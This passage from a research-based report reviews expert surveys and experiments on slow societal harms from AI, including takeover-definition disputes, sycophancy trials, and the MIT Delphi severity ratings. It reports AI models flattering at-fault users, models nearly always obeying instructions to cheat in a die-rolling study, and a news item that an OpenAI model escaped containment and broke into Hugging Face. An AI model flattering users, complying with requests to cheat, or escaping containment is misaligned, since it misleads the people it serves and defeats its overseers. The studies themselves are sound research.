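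Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar problem in the comments on the institute's summary. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, because he expected a typical takeover to leave the economy growing fast and some people alive. Someone who shared that view and put the total risk at 40% would answer 10%.

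In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully and eventually acquire most of the world's power and resources without killing anyone. This is close to gradual disempowerment, and he accepted that people might disagree about how bad it would be. He added that a permanent totalitarian regime would probably not meet the definition either.

Josh Rosenberg, who co-wrote the study, replied that the researchers had first wanted a broader definition, close to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several interviews with experts, they couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether such an outcome had occurred. Their advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

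Rosenberg also pointed out that the groups still disagreed widely about whether more than 60% of people would die, so the strict definition did not explain all of their disagreement. He welcomed Greenblatt's suggestions and hoped to write better questions about AI's control over resources and power.

His answer defends the study well as a study of mass death, since most of the gap remains when the threshold is lower. But the headline figures are not useful for judging slow societal harms, because someone could agree with the sceptics' 0.12% and still think that AI will probably ruin most of the world's courts.

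### Speed, repair and cause

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Yet their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Sceptics expected some important tasks to still require people, and they thought robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned.

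The danger from a slow harm depends on how fast the damage happens compared with how fast people can repair it. If a court system takes 20 years to decay, lawmakers who take 10 years to respond can probably save it, but if they take 40, little of it may be left.

The camps also disagree about whether repair will remain possible. Some sceptics could imagine AI causing civilisation to collapse through wars or economic disasters, after which humanity would recover. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. But that crash was obvious, and regulators still had the powers and skills to deal with it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about damage that leaves nobody able to repair it.

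The remaining disagreement is about how much of the damage to blame on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a technology determines its own effects, so they would also look at what owners, voters and regulators did. Hartzog and Silbey put more of the blame on AI's basic features.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters about very low well-being caused by AI misuse, misalignment or accidents. A structural harm, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, may involve none of these. Two forecasters could therefore picture the same unhappy society in 2090, and one might count it as harm from AI while the other blamed politics and answered zero.

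## What experts and experiments say about empathy, trust and cooperation

Researchers can test whether AI makes people less kind or honest more easily than whether it weakens courts, because they can randomly assign people to different AI systems and compare their later behavior. Experiments have found clear effects on apologies and cheating within a single session, but little or no effect on social health over several weeks. Many experts nevertheless expect AI to have damaged empathy and trust by 2035.

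### Expectations for 2035

For *Being Human in 2035*, researchers at Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts in the winter of 2024–25 how AI would change 12 human traits over the next decade. They invited more than 2,000 technologists, academics, policy staff and commentators, and encouraged them to share the survey link with others. At least one question was answered by 301 people, and about 250 to 260 answered each one. Of those who gave a location, 64% lived in North America.

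| Trait | More negative change | More positive change | Equal | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 19% | 14% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 28% | 8% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn (for comparison) | 29% | 42% | 23% | 5% |

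(The remaining experts answered "I don't know".)

In Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025), pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly four to one on empathy and moral judgement, and by nearly five to one on trust. Optimists were ahead only on curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The report describes the predicted change in the other nine traits as mostly negative, which slightly overstates the result because no more than half of the experts chose the negative answer for any trait. The experts were more balanced about the overall effect of AI on being human. Half expected it to be about equally good and bad, 23% mostly bad and 16% mostly good.

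The wording makes the answers harder to interpret. "Empathy and application of moral judgment" was a single item, so an expert who expected people to become colder but fairer had no good way to answer. Experts also gave only the direction of change for each trait, not its size. In a separate question, 61% expected deep or dramatic change in people overall, but this doesn't mean that 61% expected a deep loss of empathy.

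The researchers call the survey "nonscientific" because they did not draw a random sample. People who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. If worried experts were twice as likely to reply as the rest, 45% of the replies would be negative even if only 29% of the invited experts were worried. If they were half as likely to reply, the same 45% would mean that 62% of the invited experts were worried. Nobody knows how worry affected response rates, so the survey can't show what share of experts hold each view.

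The survey is more useful as a source of explanations that other researchers can test. Some experts feared that people would get out of practice at making moral decisions and at being with each other, because they would hand those decisions to AI and spend less time together. Some later expert studies include questions about the probability of particular declines, but this survey did not.

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the center's next survey, which was about resilience. Of more than 4,000 experts invited, 386 answered at least one question. 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Asked how resilient people would be to that change, 45% answered "a little" or "not at all", while about half expected people to be somewhat to very resilient. Many of those who wrote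 essays predicted that people would lose empathy and patience as they got used to AI companions that always try to please them. The technology policy expert Adam Thierer disagreed and predicted that people would rise to the challenge, as they have before. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they can't show whether experts became more worried between 2025 and 2026.

### Flattery and apologies

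The clearest evidence of harm comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is by giving 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all these people to be at fault, but on average the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases.

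The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards they all rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

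In the imagined disputes, people who read the flattering reply were 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. In the conversations about real conflicts, the difference was about half a point on the scale, or 10%. Flattery also made people more certain they had been right, by 25% in the real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

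The 10% figure is the best guide to everyday life because it comes from real disputes, but Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with criticism, not with neutral advice or no advice. (They found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.) The critical chatbot may therefore have caused some of the gap by talking people into apologising. If so, the harm from flattery is smaller than 10%, and a chatbot that criticises people when they deserve it could make them more willing to apologise than they are now.

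The experiments also measured intentions within minutes of the conversation. Nobody checked whether participants actually apologised, or whether they still felt the same a week later.

Flattery had just as strong an effect when the researchers told participants that a person had written the reply. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference either. So flattery from a friend might do the same damage, and AI matters mainly because it flatters more often and is always available. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice, which gives companies a reason to keep their products flattering.

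### Cheating through a machine

AI can also affect honesty by doing a dishonest task for someone. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants privately saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each spot they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

When 597 participants did this in four different ways, the share who were honest fell as their instructions became vaguer:

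| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Gave a machine an exact rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the shares were very similar among those who did. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, but someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to tell the machine to lie.

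The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty, since anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating to some degree. But their main findings also held when they compared the reported numbers instead.

However, the researchers found no evidence that people requested more cheating from a machine than from a human when they wrote instructions in ordinary sentences, as most people now do with AI. The 390 participants each wrote instructions for both, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as when participants had to write exact rules.

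When instructed to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by obeying. The AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly always complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often.

Suppose 15 of every 100 instructions ask for full cheating, about the rate in the study. Human agents would carry out seven or eight of them, and machines nearly all 15. Switching from human agents to machines would roughly double the cheating, even though nobody had become less honest. The automated police force in the imaginary country has the same problem on a larger scale, because it employs few people who might refuse an order.

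Delegation can also make people more cooperative, as it did in an earlier experiment using a game about averting a shared loss, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. One possible reason is that people who delegate must commit to a plan in advance and can't back out when others don't cooperate. Whether delegation helps or harms may therefore depend on the task and on how people give their instructions.

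### Chatbot companions and human contact

If people talk to chatbots instead of each other, they may get less practice at listening, compromising and helping. Randomised trials have found little sign of this so far. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Only 155 people finished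 the trial, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

A much larger trial had a similar result. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions changed people's social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, by only 0.04 standard deviations compared with the cold ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, which makes a large effect over one month unlikely. But everyone in this comparison used AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of either version relative to having no chatbot.

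Harm may be limited to heavy users, and an average across all users can hide it. Another four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found that people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT ended up slightly lonelier and socialised slightly less. The researchers randomly assigned the 981 participants to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum. So people whose social lives were already getting worse may have talked to the chatbot for longer.

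Studies that last a year can also fail to show whether people's in-person contact fell. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (0.17 standard deviations less for each standard deviation of use). However, the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell for anyone. They corrected for differences between the people who returned and the 63% who did not, but only for differences they had measured.

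Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to find out whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or follows it. They followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, surveying them four times in a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). An increase in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. The study was exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution. It suggests that at least part of the link between chatbots and isolation arises because isolated people turn to chatbots.

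The effect also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. In a trial described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. But one of the studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as another person did. Both results could be right if a chatbot can comfort someone briefly but can't become part of their social life. Students probably lose nothing by chatting with AI when they would otherwise be alone, but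 they might if it replaces texting a classmate.

These studies mostly measured loneliness, well-being and time spent with other people. None of them tested whether chatbot users help strangers, as Levine did with pedestrians by dropping a pen to see whether they would pick it up. Less time with friends might eventually make people less helpful to strangers, but that still needs evidence.

### From one conversation to a whole society

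A forecast for 2046 has to start with how long these effects last. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise only immediately after the conversation. Among 1,506 people in Kirk and colleagues' research who talked to the AI just once, the warm versions had made no detectable difference a month later to their wish for AI companionship. After four weeks of regular conversations, the warm versions did increase that wish, by about six points on a 100-point scale. Any lasting effect therefore probably comes from habit. But some people drop the habit, and 108 of the 439 people who returned for the second Character.AI survey had stopped using chatbots.

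The number of people exposed is also uncertain. In the British sample, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice. Asking once would have very different effects from asking after every argument, but both would count as "use".

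AI companions can affect people who never use them. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends an evening with an AI companion instead of a friend, the friend loses company too. They draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who argued that taking part in social life maintains a community's networks and trust. But the friend may call someone else, and a user who had no plans that evening doesn't deprive anyone of company.

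People may also resist AI. Some experts in the 2026 survey predicted "analog communities" and "dumb homes" where people avoid AI, and some urged employers to reserve some areas of work for humans. Users can also lose interest on their own. In the British trial, the warm AI was 11 points more engaging than the cold one at first, but only four points by the twentieth session. Companies have an incentive to counter this decline by making their products more appealing.

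A rough calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. One outcome to estimate is the fall, across a society, in the number of everyday conflicts in which someone makes amends. That fall is the product of four factors: the share of adults who take their conflicts to a flattering chatbot, the share of their conflicts it affects, the fall in amends in those conflicts, and the share of the effect that remains after people push back.

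| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who take conflicts to a flattering chatbot | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of their conflicts affected | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Fall in amends in those conflicts | 5% | 10% | 28% |
| Effect remaining after people push back | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| **Fall in amends across society** | **0.02%** | **0.8%** | **14%** |

The low case uses the share of British adults who turn to AI weekly for company or support. It assumes that flattery affects only the few conflicts these adults discuss with AI, and that half of the 10% effect in real conflicts came from the critical chatbot. In the high case, all adults seek AI advice about as often as young Americans do, and flattery changes how they handle every conflict, including those they never mention to a chatbot. The middle values are guesses. All three cases assume that people who say they are less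 willing to apologise do apologise less.

The high estimate, a 14% fall in attempts to make amends, is 700 times the low estimate of 0.02%. A 14% fall would be larger than the 10% decline in helping that Hampton found in the United States over a decade, although he measured a different kind of behaviour. A 0.02% fall would mean two fewer attempts in every 10,000, which no survey could detect. The experimental results described here don't rule out either estimate.

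Even the high estimate is a one-off drop, whereas many of the worried experts are worried about a continuing decline. For the decline to continue, each drop would have to cause another. For example, people who receive fewer apologies might offer fewer, and children might copy them. If the middle estimate of 0.8% recurred every year, amends would be down by about 15% after 20 years (1 − 0.992²⁰ ≈ 0.15). If people noticed the rudeness and began teaching their children better manners, the decline could stop after a year or two.

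Experiments on separate individuals can't detect this kind of feedback. Researchers would have to give a chatbot to some whole schools or workplaces but not others, follow them for several years, and check whether people who never used it also became less likely to apologise or help.

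## Scoring slow harms on the same scale as deaths and money

No one has yet run long trials on whole schools or workplaces, so anyone who needs a number for a slow societal harm has to rely on expert estimates. In a Delphi study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository on a single severity scale, so that readers could compare, for example, the loss of human agency with a cyberattack. The experts gave one slow risk, the centralisation of power, nearly the same severity as weapons and cyberattacks. But the scale suits some harms much better than others, and it has no measure for a decline in everyday cooperation.

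### Three rounds of answers

Experts needed two years' work on AI risk or three substantial publications to take part, and 84% had both. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves on a public form. As with the Elon University surveys, worried experts may have been more likely to reply. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

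The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the organisers sent out charts of the panel's answers along with anonymous comments, and experts could revise their ratings. Because the comments are anonymous, a famous professor's opinion gets no extra weight. Experts can also discover that they disagree only because they read a definition differently. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

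Some experts changed their minds. One revised their scores for competitive dynamics, the risk that an AI race leads developers to release unsafe systems, after comments persuaded them that cutting corners could lead to severe harm. Another kept their original estimates for overreliance. But a panel's answers can converge without becoming more accurate. The organisers also supplied AI-written summaries of the comments, which may have influenced some experts, though one expert disputed the summary on misalignment in a reply.

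Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. As a result, 163 people were eligible to rate lack of transparency but only 34 to rate environmental harm, and the scores for any two risks come from different but overlapping groups. The restriction keeps out guesses by people who know nothing about a risk, but Saeri and colleagues point out that people who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do.

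### From 100 points to one score

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

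The levels had definitions in ten columns, one for each kind of harm. Four of the columns are shown here in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Moderately offensive content at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Hate speech or false stories reaching thousands |
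| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Harassment, incitement to violence |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Mass radicalisation |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Global breakdown of truth and trust |

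The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, discrimination, civil rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the harm with the highest level, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study.

The organisers then turned each set of points into an expected severity, an average of the five levels weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

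(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

Despite its name, expected severity combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. It can also hide large differences in what experts expect. An expert who put 61 points on negligible and 39 on catastrophic would get almost the same score, 2.56.

The average also treats every step between levels as equally large. In the example, the substantial level contributes 0.90 to the score and the catastrophic level 0.25. But the catastrophic level accounts for far more expected deaths. A 5% chance of more than a million deaths adds over 50,000, while a 30% chance of 1 to 99 deaths adds fewer than 30. The probability of catastrophe is more useful than the average to anyone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes.

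### Power centralisation beside weapons

Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks each had an expected severity of 3.49. Power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The order of these five risks means very little, because an expert who moves five of their 100 points up one severity level changes a score by 0.05, the full difference between the highest and lowest of the five.

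The probability of catastrophe varied more, from 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to 12.8% for false information. Misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, had about a 17% chance of catastrophe but was not in the top five by expected severity.

The slow risks compare with weapons and cyberattacks as follows:

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
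|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks (for comparison) | 84 | 21.0% (95% interval 15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Governance failure | 155 | about 14% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | at least 11% | 11% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | over 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | over 5% | 5–10% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | over 5% | 5–10% |
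| Devaluation of human effort | 51 | over 5% | 5–10% |

(The ranges in the lower rows follow from two of the study's findings: with mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The figure for governance failure is the lower end of a range that Saeri and colleagues give for it and competitive dynamics together.)

The intervals for weapons and power centralisation overlap heavily. The two estimates differ by 3 percentage points, give or take about 9 if the two groups of raters were independent. The study therefore can't show which of the two the experts thought more likely to end in catastrophe. Mitigations cut both probabilities by roughly two-fifths.

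This gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument Saeri and colleagues cite when they discuss why power centralisation persists. But the experts had different catastrophes in mind. One worried about AI companies selling personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Another based a "severe" rating on large AI companies squeezing out start-ups, whose investors would lose between $100 million and $10 billion, which is a very different harm from people losing control of the state.

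The intervals also show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right or how much they disagree. If 65 of 80 experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 15 gave 75%, the average would be about 18%, though no expert gave a figure close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how many points to put on catastrophe. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the charts, describes the catastrophe figure as the percentage who "chose" that level, which could mislead readers because each expert spread points over all five levels.

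### Is global democratic collapse as bad as a million deaths?

The scale puts global democratic collapse on the same level as one million deaths. In a world of about eight billion people, that is one death per 8,000 people, roughly an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. Someone who would accept a greater risk of death than that to avoid living under a permanent worldwide dictatorship thinks the dictatorship is worse than a million deaths. Many people would accept that greater risk, although people who already live under a dictatorship would lose less if it became global.

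Saeri and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that the harm from authoritarian lock-in might be closer to that of 100 million deaths. On that view, a 5% chance of lock-in would be as bad as 5 million expected deaths, while a 21% chance of an attack that kills one million people would amount to 210,000 expected deaths. The attack would still rank higher in the study, because the scale has no level above 5.

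The lower levels contain stranger pairings. An authoritarian takeover and a $100 million financial loss both count as "severe", and systematic voter suppression is at the same level as a single death. Because experts had to use the highest level that applied, an expensive software failure could make a risk "severe" even if it harmed no institution.

Financial losses can also put a risk at the top of the scale. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. Others divided the $100 billion by five years and concluded that AI scams had already passed the resulting threshold of $20 billion a year. These experts were answering the same question about "catastrophe" as someone who pictured a million deaths.

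The baseline for measuring harm was also unclear. An expert on unequal performance described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so they miss out on transplants and some die. If the alternative is a blood test their insurance won't cover, the formula might not have caused those deaths. The expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The same problem makes Hampton's lost letters hard to interpret.

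Saeri and colleagues reply that experts needed a common scale, and that they adapted the best one they could find. They tested it on six people, who thought aloud as they answered. They also raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. One expert noticed that this left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team thinks agreeing on a better scale would require a separate Delphi study.

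This defence is reasonable, because without shared definitions each expert would have used a private scale that nobody could have checked. But a published scale still depends on a value judgement about how many deaths equal the loss of democracy, and a few people made that judgement for the whole panel.

### Where a decline in cooperation would go

None of the ten columns covers helping, sharing, apologising or cooperating. The closest column is for toxic or malicious content, and it includes trust only at the top level, as a global breakdown that might involve civil war. Its lower levels cover slurs, hate speech and radicalisation. The high estimate from the apology experiments is that people make amends 14% less often, and no level describes a change like that.

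The definition of overreliance mentions weaker social ties, but the experts' published comments often cite harms that are easier to count. Two experts, for example, raised serious concerns that don't indicate whether people still help one another. One ruled out "negligible" harm from overreliance because lawyers had filed court documents containing cases invented by AI, which could easily cost $10,000. The other gave a 10% chance of severe harm from loss of human agency, partly because people who depend on AI for emotional support might take their own lives.

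One exception was an expert who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of agency, citing gradual disempowerment and the permanent lock-in of today's values. The estimate fell to 5% if governments and companies adopted mitigations. The scale can therefore record a slow harm that an expert expects to end in something the columns describe, but not one that leaves people colder to each other while elections, incomes and death rates stay normal.

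Saeri and colleagues met a similar problem with AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might be able to suffer and how people should treat them. No column covered harm to an AI, so the organisers told experts to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Comments showed that experts struggled to do this, with some rating harm to AI systems and others rating harm to people who wrongly believe that AI systems are conscious. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk was nil, but thought that if AI could suffer, the suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming.

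Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of the main charts, published them in the supplement, and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the issue is unimportant. They kept overreliance in the charts, which is defensible because bad medical advice and financial losses fit the columns, but its score should carry a similar warning about weakened social ties. They come close to giving one when they say that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security threats than for gradual social change.

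### What a five-year window leaves out

If amends fell by 0.8% every year, the total decline would be about 4% after five years and 15% after 20. A survey that stops in 2030, after the first five years, would include only about a quarter of the 20-year decline. The cutoff matters even more for an institution that fails at the end of a long decline. An expert who was certain that AI would leave the world's courts unable to function in 2040 could correctly assign no points to that failure, because it would happen ten years after the survey's cutoff.

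Sudden harms don't have this problem to the same degree. If the danger stays constant, a 21% chance of a catastrophic attack in five years is equivalent to about 4.6% a year, or about 61% over 20 years. Nobody can extend the figure for a slow harm this way, because a low probability before 2030 might mean either that the harm is unlikely or that it won't have had time to develop by then.

Saeri and colleagues chose five years as a compromise because they thought three years would tie experts too closely to current systems, while 10 or 15 would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. This choice makes sense for a government deciding what to do next year. Some experts also expected slow harms to arrive quickly. One feared that job losses within five years would shrink tax receipts and lead to huge deficits and civil unrest.

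People may also have to act on a harm before it arrives. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because the world might neglect it until 2030, and the years before then could be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes. An estimate that counts only the harm done by 2030 gives such a risk a low score during the years when action would do the most good.

### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

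The organisers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. The slow risks ranked higher on this question than on expected severity. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Loss of consensus reality, which wasn't among the five most severe risks, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Overreliance had the biggest gap, ranking eighth by concern and 20th by expected severity.

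One possible reason is that different people answered the two questions. Only experts who claimed to know about overreliance rated its severity, but everyone could choose it as a concern. Most experts have seen someone trust a chatbot too much, so overreliance may have come to mind more readily than a technical risk outside their field. Saeri and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that experts may have cared about something the scale doesn't capture.

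The comments offer some evidence for the second explanation. One expert who chose overreliance deliberately left out probable risks that governments and companies were likely to fix, and looked for ones that are hard to prevent or reverse. The expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and reinforces itself. The severity scale doesn't measure whether damage can be reversed, so a $50 million loss that a company recovers from in a year gets the same level as one that permanently ruins a town.

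The two lists also measure different things. A risk can rank high on the concern list if a minority of experts put it in their top three, even if everyone else leaves it out. Overreliance ranked eighth, though at most 21.6% of experts chose it. Expected severity averages every rating of a risk, including those from experts who expect little harm.

The five-year window is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the question about concerns covered the same period, though some experts may have looked beyond 2030 anyway. Since the study's data are public, researchers could check whether the people who rated overreliance as mild also chose it as a top concern. If they did, the scale probably missed something they cared about. If most of the people who chose it hadn't rated it, familiarity would be the better explanation.

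### Eighteen risks at 10%

In the best-known result, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported this in July, a week after news that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The experts had given their final answers eight months earlier.

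The 18 figures can't be combined into one chance of catastrophe, because they don't show how the risks are related. Suppose each risk has exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if the risks are independent, but 10% if a single chain of events would set off all 18 or none. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

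The categories also overlap. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, regulators fail to check it, and a terrorist uses it to make a virus that kills two million people. That one event could count as a catastrophe under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That may be true, but Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a convenient reference point, and they say that small changes to the scale's definitions could move individual risks across it.

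Overlap between risks makes the figure for governance failure especially hard to interpret. One expert gave it a 40% chance of catastrophe because weak oversight leads to racing and unsafe deployment, with autonomous weapons as the example. Another expert, rating lack of transparency, gave that risk a low chance of harm because its consequences belonged under other headings. Two people who agreed about the future could therefore rate governance failure differently, one at 40% and the other close to zero, depending on whether they counted what it leads to. The panel's figure of about 14% averages answers that count those consequences with answers that don't, and an unknown part of it comes from wars and attacks that would leave many of the world's courts and legislatures working.

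## How the question, the time horizon and the panel change the answer

The experts in the Delphi study all answered the same questions about the same five years. Other surveys used different questions, horizons and panels, and their figures for serious harm from AI range from less than 0.1% to 70%. Part of that range reflects disagreement about the future, but much of it comes from how the organisers asked. Most organisers asked about countable events, such as deaths and financial losses. A few asked about institutions, but none of the surveys below included a question about whether people will become less willing to help one another.

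### Likelihood, damage and worry

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 118 experts and 396 voters to separately rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 AI risks. Which risk seems to worry experts most depends on the question, because they rated an economic risk as the most likely and an existential risk as having the greatest impact.

One of the 18 risks, the deterioration of knowledge, comes close to a slow societal harm. Gruetzemacher and colleagues grouped it with accidents, but people can lose knowledge even when every AI system works as intended, which would make the risk structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. An average for the whole group is weak evidence about the deterioration of knowledge in particular.

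Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and they wanted slower AI development. Multiplying likelihood by impact to estimate expected harm widens small gaps like these. If a voter rates both 20% higher than an expert does, the voter's estimate of expected harm is 44% higher (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). But if voters give higher numbers to everything, they could still rank the risks in the same order as the experts.

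Many Americans still want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), respondents worried about jobs and had little confidence in either political party to manage AI, but the headline question doesn't show which harms they had in mind.

According to Tech Brew (2025), researchers at University College London surveyed AI researchers around the world in the summer of 2024. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than offering a list of risks, and more than 4,000 people in over 90 countries answered. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that respondents wrote about misinformation, jobs and broader effects on society, including changes in norms and relationships, and that the answers do not support the view that the field is fixated on existential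 threats.

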